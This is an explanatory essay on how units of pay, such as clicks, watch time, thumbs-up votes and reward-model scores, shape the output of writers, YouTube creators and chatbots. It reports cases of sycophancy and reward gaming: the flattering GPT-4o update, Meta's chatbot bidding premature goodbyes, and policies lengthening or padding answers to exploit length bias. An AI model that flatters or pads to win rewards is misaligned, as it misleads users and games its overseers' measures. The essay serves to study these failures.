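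The election alone cannot explain why one group moved toward politics and the other did not, because writers were randomly assigned and both groups wrote for the same readers on the same days. The groups' views and output had also followed similar trends beforehand. But the election may well have made the difference larger than in a quieter year, and the 2019 version suggests that writers elsewhere might have turned to entertainment instead.

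Even with random assignment, the groups could compete with each other. Editors often rejected articles that duplicated existing ones, so if a click-paid writer submitted a political story first, a fixed-fee writer often had to find another subject. The share of political articles in the fixed-fee group did fall during the experiment. The 33-point difference therefore probably overstates how far coverage would shift if a site moved everyone to payment by click. Without this competition, some of the extra views might also have gone to fixed-fee writers. The site was evidently satisfied, since it later moved all its writers to a revised form of payment by view.

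### Thumbs-up feedback and GPT-4o

For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to a click is probably the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. Users press it after seeing the answer, so a catchy opening is not enough, but the rating still records a quick reaction rather than whether the advice turned out to be good.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together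 weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

This only partly supports the comparison with payment by click. OpenAI said that each of the changes, including those to the model's memory and the freshness of its data, "may have played a part", and called this an early assessment. Neither statement includes a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs-up reward, so we can't tell how much of the flattery the reward caused.

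The evidence is clearer on how user approval affected the decision to release the model. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' response. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that managers overruled the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone when tests showed that users kept coming back.

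Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta ran a comparison much closer to the Kenyan experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would give an answer a heart emoji, or "Love" reaction. They then trained three versions of a language model on this prediction and on rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight given to the prediction. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

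| Weight on predicted "Love" reactions | Change in "Love" reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users reacted to only about one message in a thousand, so even the 28% increase meant roughly three more hearts per 10,000 answers. The answers changed more visibly. They became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and the two versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often left a heart at the end of a conversation. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished talking.

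As in Kenya, the unit of pay changed the tone, but here the tone became more positive. The helpfulness scores came from another reward model rather than users, so they are only indirect evidence that the answers got worse.

Length changed by 2% or less. To guard against length bias, Han and colleagues had made sure the reward model's scores were only weakly correlated with length. Both versions trained for hearts used that reward model, so the test can't show whether a reward model with a stronger length bias would have produced longer answers as well as more goodbyes.

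## Payment by watch time: YouTube after 2012

Before 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favored videos that drew many views, which gave video makers much the same reason to chase clicks as writers paid by the pageview. A video with a misleading thumbnail (the still image that advertises it) could attract viewers who soon stopped watching. In a 2012 blog post, YouTube said it had been rewarding clicks "rather than the videos that actually kept viewers engaged". It now favored videos that increased the time viewers spent on the site, including time spent on whatever they watched next.

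A video's ranking affects how many people see it, and creators earn money from the advertisements those people see, so the minute watched indirectly became a unit of pay.

YouTube's view count began to fall in January 2012, when the ranking change started, according to Softpedia (2012). The average time spent on each video rose from 2.96 minutes in March 2011 to 3.39 in January 2012 and 3.95 by May 2012. Over 40% of this increase came before the new ranking could have had much effect, so it probably had other causes too. Softpedia also reported that total viewing time had fallen along with views, whereas YouTube's post said that viewing time rose immediately, though the two may refer to different months. Neither source gives the length of the videos.

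YouTube's post mentions that some creators had already shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share, while others had lengthened them to collect more minutes. It advised against both, and pointed out that a longer video may lose its audience. Even so, if viewers watch an average of four minutes of a five-minute video, a ten-minute version gains more watch time per view as long as they stay for more than four minutes on average. Filler before the main event might achieve this because viewers have to sit through it, but filler at the end is unlikely to, since they can leave once they have what they came for. Payment per page read gave Kindle authors a similar reason to move readers through extra material.

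### The ten-minute rule

Advertising gave creators a separate reason to make longer videos. A creator could allow only one ad break in a video shorter than ten minutes, but as many as they liked in one of ten minutes or more. The ranking system used the time people spent watching, but the ad rule used the video's length, so adding ten seconds to a video just under ten minutes could lift the limit on ads while barely changing watch time.

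The economist Anna Kerkhof studied the rule's effects on German channels in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, published in 2024. The 2021 version describes the method in detail and cites anecdotal estimates that creators earn $3 to $5 per 1,000 views for each ad. The table uses $4 and assumes that every viewer sees every ad.

| Video | Ad breaks | Views | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine minutes | 1 | 100,000 | $400 |
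| Ten minutes | 3 | 100,000 | $1,200 |
| Ten minutes, if the extra ads drive away half the audience | 3 | 50,000 | $600 |

A longer video with three ad breaks would earn more than a shorter one with a single break unless it lost at least two-thirds of the audience. In practice, some viewers leave before the later ads. Fine Brothers Entertainment, a video company, used to place an ad seven or eight minutes into an 11-minute video. Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm* reports that the company found viewers more likely to sit through the ad at five or six minutes.

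YouTube lowered the minimum length for videos with mid-video ads from ten minutes to eight at the end of July 2020. Digiday's *YouTube's lowered mid-roll ad requirement may lead to shorter videos from publishers* suggested that YouTube may have wanted to remove the incentive to pad. YouTube probably also wanted to show more ads. 9to5Google (2020) reported that it would turn on mid-video ads in existing videos that qualified, even where creators had previously opted out, unless they objected by July 27. The minimum is still eight minutes, according to YouTube's *Manage mid-roll ad breaks in long videos*. Creators no longer need to stretch eight minutes of material to ten, but they still have a reason to stretch seven minutes to eight.

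### How Kerkhof isolated the effect of the rule

To measure the effect of the ten-minute rule, Kerkhof used a change that took creators by surprise. Few of them knew about the rule until November 2015, when YouTube released a new tool for placing ad breaks. The tool always displayed the option of adding more breaks, and let creators drag them along a timeline. Simply comparing long and short videos would not have isolated the rule's effect, because creators who care more about money may make longer videos and also choose different subjects.

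Kerkhof collected videos uploaded between January 2013 and January 2017 and kept only channels whose median video was shorter than ten minutes before the tool appeared. The main analysis covers 10,599 channels that carried ads and about 1.07 million videos. Kerkhof counted a channel as having gained the option of extra ads if its share of videos between ten and fourteen minutes rose by at least five percentage points. About a quarter of the channels met this test.

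These channels had still chosen to lengthen their videos, so Kerkhof used each channel's earlier median video length as an instrument, a variable that affects the choice but should not otherwise affect the outcome. A channel that usually made eight-minute videos needed two more minutes to pass the ten-minute threshold, while one that made three-minute videos needed seven. If neither channel knew about the rule at the time, their earlier video lengths reflected style or habit rather than a plan to show more ads.

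Each extra minute in the median length of a channel's earlier videos made the channel about 2.9 percentage points more likely to gain the option of extra ads, and made its videos about 0.6 points less likely to cover popular subjects after the tool appeared. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an estimated fall of about 20 points in the likelihood of covering popular subjects, for channels that gained the option because they were close to the threshold.

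### Longer videos on less popular subjects

After November 2015, videos began to cluster just above ten minutes. The table shows how much more common videos were just above that length than just below it. Its figures are converted from Kerkhof's logarithmic estimates.

| Channels, by usual length before the tool | Before November 2015 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to ten minutes (70th to 80th percentile) | 18% | 50% |
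| Further from ten minutes (20th to 30th percentile) | 0.4% | 30% |

Kerkhof takes the small gaps in the earlier period as evidence that these creators did not know about the rule. But the 18% gap is statistically significant, so some creators closer to the threshold may already have known. Kerkhof found a similar result when repeating the main analysis on channels with shorter videos, whose creators were less likely to have come across the rule.

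Creators made little use of the option to add more ad breaks. In a random sample of 500 channels, the average number of ad breaks in videos of ten minutes or more rose from 0.86 to 1.04, and only about a fifth of these videos had more than one. The study therefore estimates the effect of being allowed more ads, not of each additional ad. It also did not assess what filled the extra minutes, so it can show that creators lengthened videos to qualify but not how much of the added length was padding.

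Kerkhof counted a video as popular content if its creator had given it at least one keyword from the 1% that drew the most views in its category that month. About 45% of videos met this test at first, so a fall of 20 percentage points is close to half. In a German summary, *Werbung und Themenvielfalt auf YouTube* (2024), Kerkhof puts the fall at 22.6 points. The fall is larger if the top 2% of keywords count as popular, but much smaller and not statistically significant if only the top 0.5% do.

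Kerkhof's explanation is that viewers dislike ads and count them against a video. Creators of gaming videos or makeup tutorials have many competitors, so their viewers can easily switch to a channel with fewer ads. A creator with a more unusual subject can show more ads without losing viewers. In support of this, Kerkhof found a similar fall of about 20 points in videos on subjects that many other channels covered. Comments also came from fewer people, which suggests a more loyal audience.

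The Kenyan writers paid by click moved toward a popular subject, politics, but their readers saw no extra ads when they did. Kerkhof makes a similar comparison with a Chinese blogging platform, where sharing ad revenue led bloggers to cover more popular subjects and the ads did not intrude on the reader. Together these results suggest that how a unit of pay affects subject matter depends partly on how much the ads intrude on the audience.

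Channels that gained the option uploaded about two more videos a month, although the multitask model might predict fewer if each video takes longer to make. The shift away from popular subjects came almost entirely from channels with at least 1,000 subscribers, which had more to gain from extra ads. Music and comedy channels hardly lengthened their videos in response to the rule, perhaps because songs have a natural length and jokes are less funny when the punchline is delayed.

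Views rose, while the share of likes among all likes and dislikes fell by four percentage points from 91%. The increase in views is the less certain result. Kerkhof's main estimate is above 40%, but it shrinks by about a third and is only weakly significant once the analysis allows each channel its own trend over time. YouTube also takes a share of ad revenue, so its ranking system may have favored videos with more ad breaks, and the extra views would then be weak evidence of quality. The fall in the share of likes is ambiguous too, since viewers may have disliked the ads rather than the videos.

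### Does YouTube favor long videos?

YouTube's *Search & discovery tips* states that its system "doesn’t favor any particular format". In a September 2026 interview, Todd Beaupré, who oversees growth and discovery at the company, said that YouTube recommends longer videos to people watching on television because those viewers want them and don't want to pick up the remote every few minutes. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* notes that the interview included no data to support this.

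Viewers' preferences cannot fully explain what happened in Germany. A growing taste for long videos would not make video lengths cluster just above ten minutes. It should have affected channels with and without ads, yet the share of videos between ten and fourteen minutes rose only on channels with ads. This is evidence about the advertising rule, but it does not show that the recommendation system favors length, and it predates the recent growth in television viewing.

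According to YouTube's help page, the ranking uses both the average time viewers spend on a video and the average percentage they watch. Greater length helps a video on time but usually hurts it on percentage, so the net effect depends on the weights, which Beaupré said vary between viewers and even for the same viewer at different times. Beaupré also said that YouTube does not assume all time is valuable, and gave the example of someone who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. The company uses surveys to measure satisfaction separately from time spent.

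In 2018 the Pew Research Center, an American research organization, found that YouTube's recommendations led to progressively longer videos. It made 174,117 "random walks" through the site, each starting from a random video and following the suggestions (Tubefilter, *YouTube’s Recommendation Algorithm Suggests Increasingly Longer Videos, Study Finds*, 2018). No viewer was choosing among the suggestions, so viewers' choices during the walks cannot explain the pattern. The system may still have learned to suggest longer videos from what other people had watched, which would fit YouTube's account.

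### Recent figures on length and viewing time

Creators around the world uploaded 1.3 million videos of 20 minutes or more in July 2022 and 8.5 million in June 2024, according to figures from the analytics company Tubular Labs in Digiday's *Why longer videos are becoming more commonplace on YouTube*. These figures count uploads, and people may not be watching the videos to the end. Television could account for part of the increase. EMARKETER's *Long-form YouTube is becoming a serious TV-equivalent media buy* forecasts that about 71% of YouTube's American viewers will watch on television sets in 2026. According to the same article, YouTube shares revenue from Premium, its ad-free subscription, based on watch time. Creators are therefore paid that income by the minute, much as Kindle authors are paid by the page.

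Other data show people spending less time on each video. Metricool, which sells tools for managing YouTube channels, compared February 2025 with February 2026, using about 800,000 videos in all. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Views Rose While Long-Form Ad Revenue Fell, Data Shows* gives these averages for long-form videos, which exclude YouTube's short vertical clips.

| Average per video | February 2025 | February 2026 |
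|---|---|---|
| Views | 3,405 | 5,985 |
| Minutes watched per view | 3.98 | 2.51 |
| Estimated ad revenue | $2.65 | $1.20 |

Total viewing time per video rose by 11%, but ad revenue fell by 55%. A creator paid strictly by the minute watched would have earned more, and one paid by the view would have earned much more. Metricool attributes the fall in revenue to shorter viewing, which leaves fewer chances to show an ad partway through. But Metricool did not say whether the same accounts appear in both months, so a change in the mix of channels could have produced some of the difference.

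Watch time also determines which channels can earn ad revenue at all. PPC Land reports that from February 2027, a new channel will need 8,000 hours of qualifying watch time, twice the previous requirement, or 20 million qualifying views of short clips. A channel can reach 8,000 hours with 192,000 views averaging 2.5 minutes each, or with half as many averaging five minutes.

### Chatbots rewarded for longer conversations

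A chatbot company can reward conversation length in a similar way. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers did this at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. They wanted a chatbot that would hold users' interest, but paying people to rate thousands of replies was expensive, so they used what users did next as a free substitute.

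In the simplest version, Irvine and colleagues labelled a reply as engaging if the user sent another message, so only the last reply in a conversation got a negative label. They trained a reward model to predict these labels from the reply and the conversation before it. For each new message, the chatbot then wrote several replies, four in one set of tests, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. The language model did not change, so any effect came from choosing among replies it could already write.

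The researchers compared users who received these selected replies with users who received ordinary ones. Selection increased the average number of messages a user sent in a session by up to 70%. Reward models trained on more data did better, with a gain of about 50% from 24 million examples. In a separate thirty-day test on groups of at least 10,000 new users, selection raised the share who kept returning by more than 30%.

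The unit here is the user's next message, so a wordy reply is rewarded only if it keeps the conversation going. The reward may still discourage useful answers, because it always counts the last reply as a failure, even if the user leaves satisfied. Someone who asks when the library closes will probably stop once they know, so a chatbot could score higher by asking which library they mean. Meta's model trained for "Love" reactions had the opposite problem and said goodbye too often.

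Irvine and colleagues were building a chatbot for entertainment, where a long conversation is a more reasonable sign of success. The increase in returning users suggests that the replies did more than prolong a single session. But *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), a study of an earlier social chatbot, found that users' ratings rose with the number of turns in a conversation and then fell. The study attributed the fall to the chatbot's limited material, which meant it eventually stopped being interesting. Ratings also rose with the average length of the chatbot's replies, although this was only a correlation.

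### OpenAI on time spent and advertising

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* that it did not want ChatGPT to hold people's attention. It said that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product was often "a sign it worked". It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

OpenAI says in the same statement that it looks at whether users return each day, week or month. This avoids rewarding a chatbot for dragging out a single conversation. But people can return for flattery as well as for good advice, and return visits reportedly counted in favor of the flattering GPT-4o update. Chai raised a similar measure by more than 30%.

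Advertising gives OpenAI a financial reason to want people to use ChatGPT more. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had earlier said it had "no active plans to pursue advertising", according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI has no immediate plans for ChatGPT advertising*. In January 2026 OpenAI published principles for ads in ChatGPT, promising that ads would not influence answers and repeating that it does not optimize for time spent. Reece (2026), a blogger who quoted the principles, doubted that they would be easy to keep, because a company that makes money from ads will find it hard not to optimize for more ads.

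OpenAI then began testing ads on its free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says the money helps fund wider access. Advertisers can pay each time an ad appears or each time someone clicks it, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. A user who sends more messages probably gives the company more opportunities to show ads, though advertisers don't pay by the minute of conversation. People on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept a lower daily limit on messages.

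## Length bias in reward models: how large it is and where it comes from

Chai Research rewarded long conversations on purpose. In standard RLHF, developers only ask which of two answers is better, yet answers tend to get longer after training. In 2023 Singhal and colleagues traced this mainly to the reward model. Researchers had noticed it for years but had mostly attributed it to the reinforcement learning algorithm. The 2023 study used language models with 7 billion parameters, which are small and weak by current standards, but much of the later research on length bias builds on it.

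### Reward gains within length bands

Singhal and colleagues used three sets of preference pairs. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, ranked by upvotes. RLCD consists of conversations in which a language model was told to write one helpful answer and one unhelpful one, and the helpful one counts as preferred without any human vote.

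Training raised both the average reward and the average length on all three. To separate the two effects, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band.

An invented example shows why this works. Suppose that before training, 90 of 100 answers have about 110 tokens and a reward of 0.2, while the other ten have about 210 tokens and a reward of 1. After training, 90 answers are long and ten are short, but the reward within each length band is unchanged. The average reward still rises from 0.28 to 0.92, entirely because more of the answers are long.

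The last column of the table gives the part of the real gain that remained within bands.

| Data | Average tokens before training | After training | Gain in reward | Share of gain independent of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 2% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 27% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 53% |

On WebGPT, almost all the improvement came from longer answers. The 2% is only a rough estimate, because answers grew so much that few length bands contained answers from both before and after training. The researchers repeated the comparison with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the WebGPT answers closer to their original length. The share of the improvement that didn't come from length was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length before training and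 had little room to grow.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then took the reward model away and rewarded the policy only for length. The reward for an answer was

1 − |length / target length − 1|.

An answer of exactly the target length scores 1 and an answer half as long scores 0.5, regardless of content. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of AI judges, designed to imitate human raters, then compared the resulting answers with the starting model's answers. The table gives each method's win rate, with average length in brackets.

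| Data | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight answers from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230 tokens) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |

A formula that ignores content did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preference pairs. The AI judges may have simply preferred long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but the last column suggests that this preference doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight ordinary answers produced more text than the length formula did, but a much lower win rate.

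The KL penalty may explain the difference. Without it, the length formula produced even longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD, but its win rates fell to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, which the starting model would rarely write, so the policy has to reach the target length by describing things in more detail. If they are right, a reward based only on length improved the content as a side effect.

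### From a slight imbalance to a strong correlation

The preference pairs themselves leaned only slightly toward length.

| Data | Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Correlation between reward and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

To get the correlations, Singhal and colleagues had the reward model score eight answers to each of many prompts, correlated the scores with the answers' lengths within each prompt, and averaged the results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score rises in a straight line with length, and 0 would mean that the two have no linear relationship.

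A reward model can learn the 56% preference for longer answers without exaggerating it and still produce scores that correlate strongly with length. Because scores lack the noise of votes, a model that had learned only that longer answers win 56% of the time would give the longer answer a slightly higher score every time, and its correlation with length would be close to 1. The high correlation therefore means that little besides length was affecting the scores. The accuracy figures fit this interpretation. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer would be right 55.7% of the time, and the trained reward model did only six percentage points better.

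Singhal and colleagues also trained reward models for five passes over the data and recorded, for each pair of answers, how far the preferred answer's score exceeded the other's. For most pairs this margin stayed near zero, so the model had learned almost nothing from them. The longer answer had usually been preferred in pairs the model ranked correctly by a large margin, and the shorter one in pairs it got wrong by a large margin. The researchers infer that a small number of easy pairs, which fit the rule that longer is better, have a disproportionate effect on training. The reasons behind the other preferences are harder to learn.

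This would explain why length bias can survive in balanced data. Evening out the lengths in RLCD's training pairs, one of several remedies tried, only lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62. A larger, 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate. Training directly on the preference pairs with DPO also lengthened answers, from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, so the effect does not require a separate reward model.

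Length bias also depends on what raters are judging. When they judge harmlessness, a short refusal is often the most harmless answer available. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on such judgments, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. Training a policy on that reward model did not lengthen the answers.

Other researchers attribute more of the bias to the raters. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a reward model on preference data from Anthropic and found that its scores rose with length across 4,000 answers. They treat length as a confounder and suggest that annotators may favor longer sentences. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, assume that length can influence a human label directly, apart from the quality of the answer. They argue that more data of the same kind would not remove the bias,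 because the error is in the labels.

Length bias can also appear without biased votes. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a standard reward model whose training data had no explicit preference for length. Its scores still had a correlation of 0.53 with length on RM-Bench, a test set for reward models. This supports the view that the bias arises partly in learning, though biased votes and learning could both contribute to it in the same system.

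### How training enlarges a small preference

The policy can then turn a slight lean in the reward model into a near-certainty. Suppose that two answers to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model gives the longer one an extra 0.4 for its length alone. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted share of votes for the longer answer is

exp(0.4) / (exp(0.4) + 1) = 60%.

This is almost the same as the share of Stack pairs in which the longer answer was preferred. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer, relative to the shorter one, by exp(0.4/β). With β = 0.1, this is exp(4), or about 55. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model would give the longer one 98% of the time. If the starting model gave the longer one 10% of the time, the trained model would give it 86% of the time.

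The longer answer can win even when it is worse. If voters who ignored length would choose the shorter answer 55% of the time, the shorter answer has an advantage of 0.2. But the length bonus still puts the longer answer ahead by 0.2, and training multiplies its odds by about 7.

The effect compounds. If every additional 100 tokens added another 0.4 to the reward, an answer 200 tokens longer would score 0.8 higher, and its odds would rise about 3,000-fold. But a reward model is unlikely to give the same bonus at every length, and training may stop before the optimum.

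A weaker KL penalty (a lower β) should increase the effect, and on WebGPT it did. Answers averaged 120 tokens with β at 0.12 and 230 with β at 0.04. On RLCD the stronger penalty made no real difference to length, so β is evidently not the only factor that affects it.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Developers have known about length bias for several years, and some now select their preference data to avoid it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Four were at or near the state of the art, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was a 2023 OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a smaller type of language model.

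| Reward model | Correlation with length, all prompts together | Same prompt, general instructions | Same prompt, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Length bias looks widespread in the first column of figures but nearly gone from the newer models in the other two. The columns differ because the first pools answers to different prompts. A request for a detailed travel plan may draw long answers that score well, and a trick question may draw short answers that score badly. Pooling them produces a correlation between length and score even if length makes no difference among the answers to either prompt. Only differences between answers to the same prompt affect what the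 policy learns, so the correlations within a prompt are the better guide.

The correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues reported were also within prompts. The newer models' correlations on general instructions are much smaller, between −0.06 and 0.13. The comparison is inexact because the two studies used different prompts and different models to write the answers, and a correlation depends on how much the answers vary in length and quality.

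Even a weak correlation between score and length favors longer answers when a system picks the highest-scoring of many. If scores and lengths follow a normal distribution, the highest-scoring of 64 answers will be about 0.3 standard deviations longer than average at a correlation of 0.13, and about 1.7 standard deviations longer at 0.72.

Fein and colleagues also ran a more direct test using school mathematics problems. For each problem, they had a language model write a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. They then had it expand the correct solution to an average of 477 words without changing the answer. A reward model that scores only correctness should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is short or long.

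| Reward model | Chose the correct solution at ordinary length | Chose the correct solution after lengthening |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model could not tell right from wrong when the solutions had similar lengths, so its 84% on the lengthened solutions almost entirely reflects a preference for length. The four newer models have the opposite problem. Skywork-Qwen-8B chose the wrong solution 15% of the time at ordinary length, but 29% of the time when the correct one was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting when they selected training data to remove the preference for verbose answers. Rewriting the solutions to lengthen them may also have made them worse in other ways,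 which would explain some of the increase in errors.

Extra words can also lower a score for other reasons. When Fein and colleagues added an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure", to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The added words made the answers slightly longer but less confident, and the loss of confidence evidently outweighed any benefit from the extra length.

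Other tests still find a preference for length. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) split a standard benchmark by whether the better answer was longer or shorter. A reward model that judged quality well and used length only as a sign of quality should do about equally well on both groups. FsfairX was right 95% of the time when the better answer was longer and 78% when it was shorter. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a much larger model that led the benchmark's ranking in December 2025, was right 97% of the time when the better answer was longer and 96% when it was shorter.

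The large model did not repeat that near-perfect result on RM-Bench. Its accuracy was 93% when the better answer had the more elaborate style, but 52%, close to chance, on the harder pairs where the worse answer did. Style here includes formatting as well as length, so these results don't show how much of the drop is due to length.

Shinoda and colleagues give an example of such an error. A user asks why leaves change color in autumn. A short answer correctly explains that chlorophyll fades and reveals other pigments, while a long one, with bold text and several paragraphs, invents an "autumn hormone". FsfairX scored the long answer higher, but only by 0.016, which corresponds to a predicted 50.4% of votes. Counting this simply as an error hides how small the lead is. With β = 0.1, it would raise the odds of the false answer by only 17%.

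The most important measure is how much a policy's answers grow. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, without a length penalty. Its answers grew from 192 tokens to an average of 204, or about 6%, compared with 130% in the 2023 WebGPT experiment. The researchers used a different algorithm and capped answers at 256 tokens during training, which limited their growth, but the result is still consistent with the weak correlations in the newer reward models.

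### Human raters and AI judges

Developers often use language models in place of human raters to label preference pairs and to compare finished systems. If AI judges have a stronger length bias than people, using them could bring back some of the bias that careful human rating had reduced.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five AI judges on 50 pairs, each containing an answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. A language model wrote the expansions and was told to elaborate without adding new facts, so an unbiased judge should call these pairs ties or slightly favor the short version. Soumik measured length bias as the share of pairs in which the judge chose the long answer minus the share in which it chose the short one.

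| AI judge | Preference for the expanded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

Claude Sonnet 4's preference for short answers rests on a net difference of six pairs, so it may be due to chance. The gap between Claude and Llama is much too large to be explained that way. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the differences among them suggest that a developer should test the model it plans to use.

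On the same scale, the human votes in WebGPT come to +0.11 and the upvotes in Stack to +0.19. Both are lower than the scores of the three judges that favored length, even though longer answers in WebGPT and Stack could contain more information, while the expanded answers were not supposed to add any. This suggests that people are less biased than those judges, but the tasks were too different for a firm conclusion.

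*AudioJudge* (2025) examined pairs of spoken answers that had received equal ratings but differed in length by at least five tokens. Every AI judge it tested chose the longer answer more often. The test set is named after Chatbot Arena, where people rate the answers. If people also rated these answers, the AI judges favored length where people had no clear preference. *AudioJudge* says the bias mainly affects pairs that are close in quality. Ties made up about a fifth of its data, and the judges' overall ranking of systems hardly changed.

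Formatting shows a similar pattern. Soumik asked two people to compare 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, lists and bold text. The people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five AI judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. Two raters are too few to represent people in general, but the gap between them and the four judges is wide. Formatting also complicates the evidence on length, since longer answers often have more of it.

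### When a longer answer deserves a higher score

A preference for longer answers may be partly justified. One question in the WebGPT experiment asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet could separate. Before training, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups and gave no reason. Afterwards it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, and explained at length why the magnet would not work on the other three. Much of the explanation was unnecessary, but a rater would have been right to prefer the longer answer.

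Longer answers may also be better in ways other than length. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit posts about a personal conflict in which other users had judged the writer to be at fault. After accounting for the model and the prompt, answers that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than answers that did not, presumably because disagreeing with someone takes more explanation. In this setting, a reward model with a mild preference for length would happen to favor the less flattering answer.

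*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarizes research that offers the most systematic defense of length. That research splits an answer's win rate into two parts, one for desirable qualities unrelated to length and one for the amount of information, and concludes that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. But it measures information by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt, so the car park's hours in the library example would count as information even for a visitor who arrives on foot.

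Lamparth and colleagues make the distinction precise by calling a feature such as length spurious if it adds no information about an answer's true quality once the prompt and all the other measured features are known. By this definition, length can be correlated with quality and still be spurious. Wang and colleagues use a stricter, causal test, under which a reward model is free of length bias only if its score would stay the same when an answer's length changed and everything else that matters did not. They note that it is hard to change length alone, because cutting a 100-word answer to 50 words usually removes some of its content.

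Since votes don't record why an answer won, the best evidence comes from altering answers in a known way. Soumik paired the test of expanded answers with 25 complete answers that had been cut to about 40% of their length, so that the longer version contained more content. The longer version should win both tests if a judge goes only by length, but only the second if it goes only by content. All five judges recognized missing content, preferring the complete answer at least 88% of the time, but Llama and the two Gemini models also rewarded elaboration that added nothing.

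Another approach is to keep the length the same and change the content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) had a language model rewrite an answer as a vague overview of many points, and then as a specific answer of about the same length that covered one point in depth. If a reward model scores the overview higher, length cannot be the reason. More likely, it is scoring breadth as if it were completeness.

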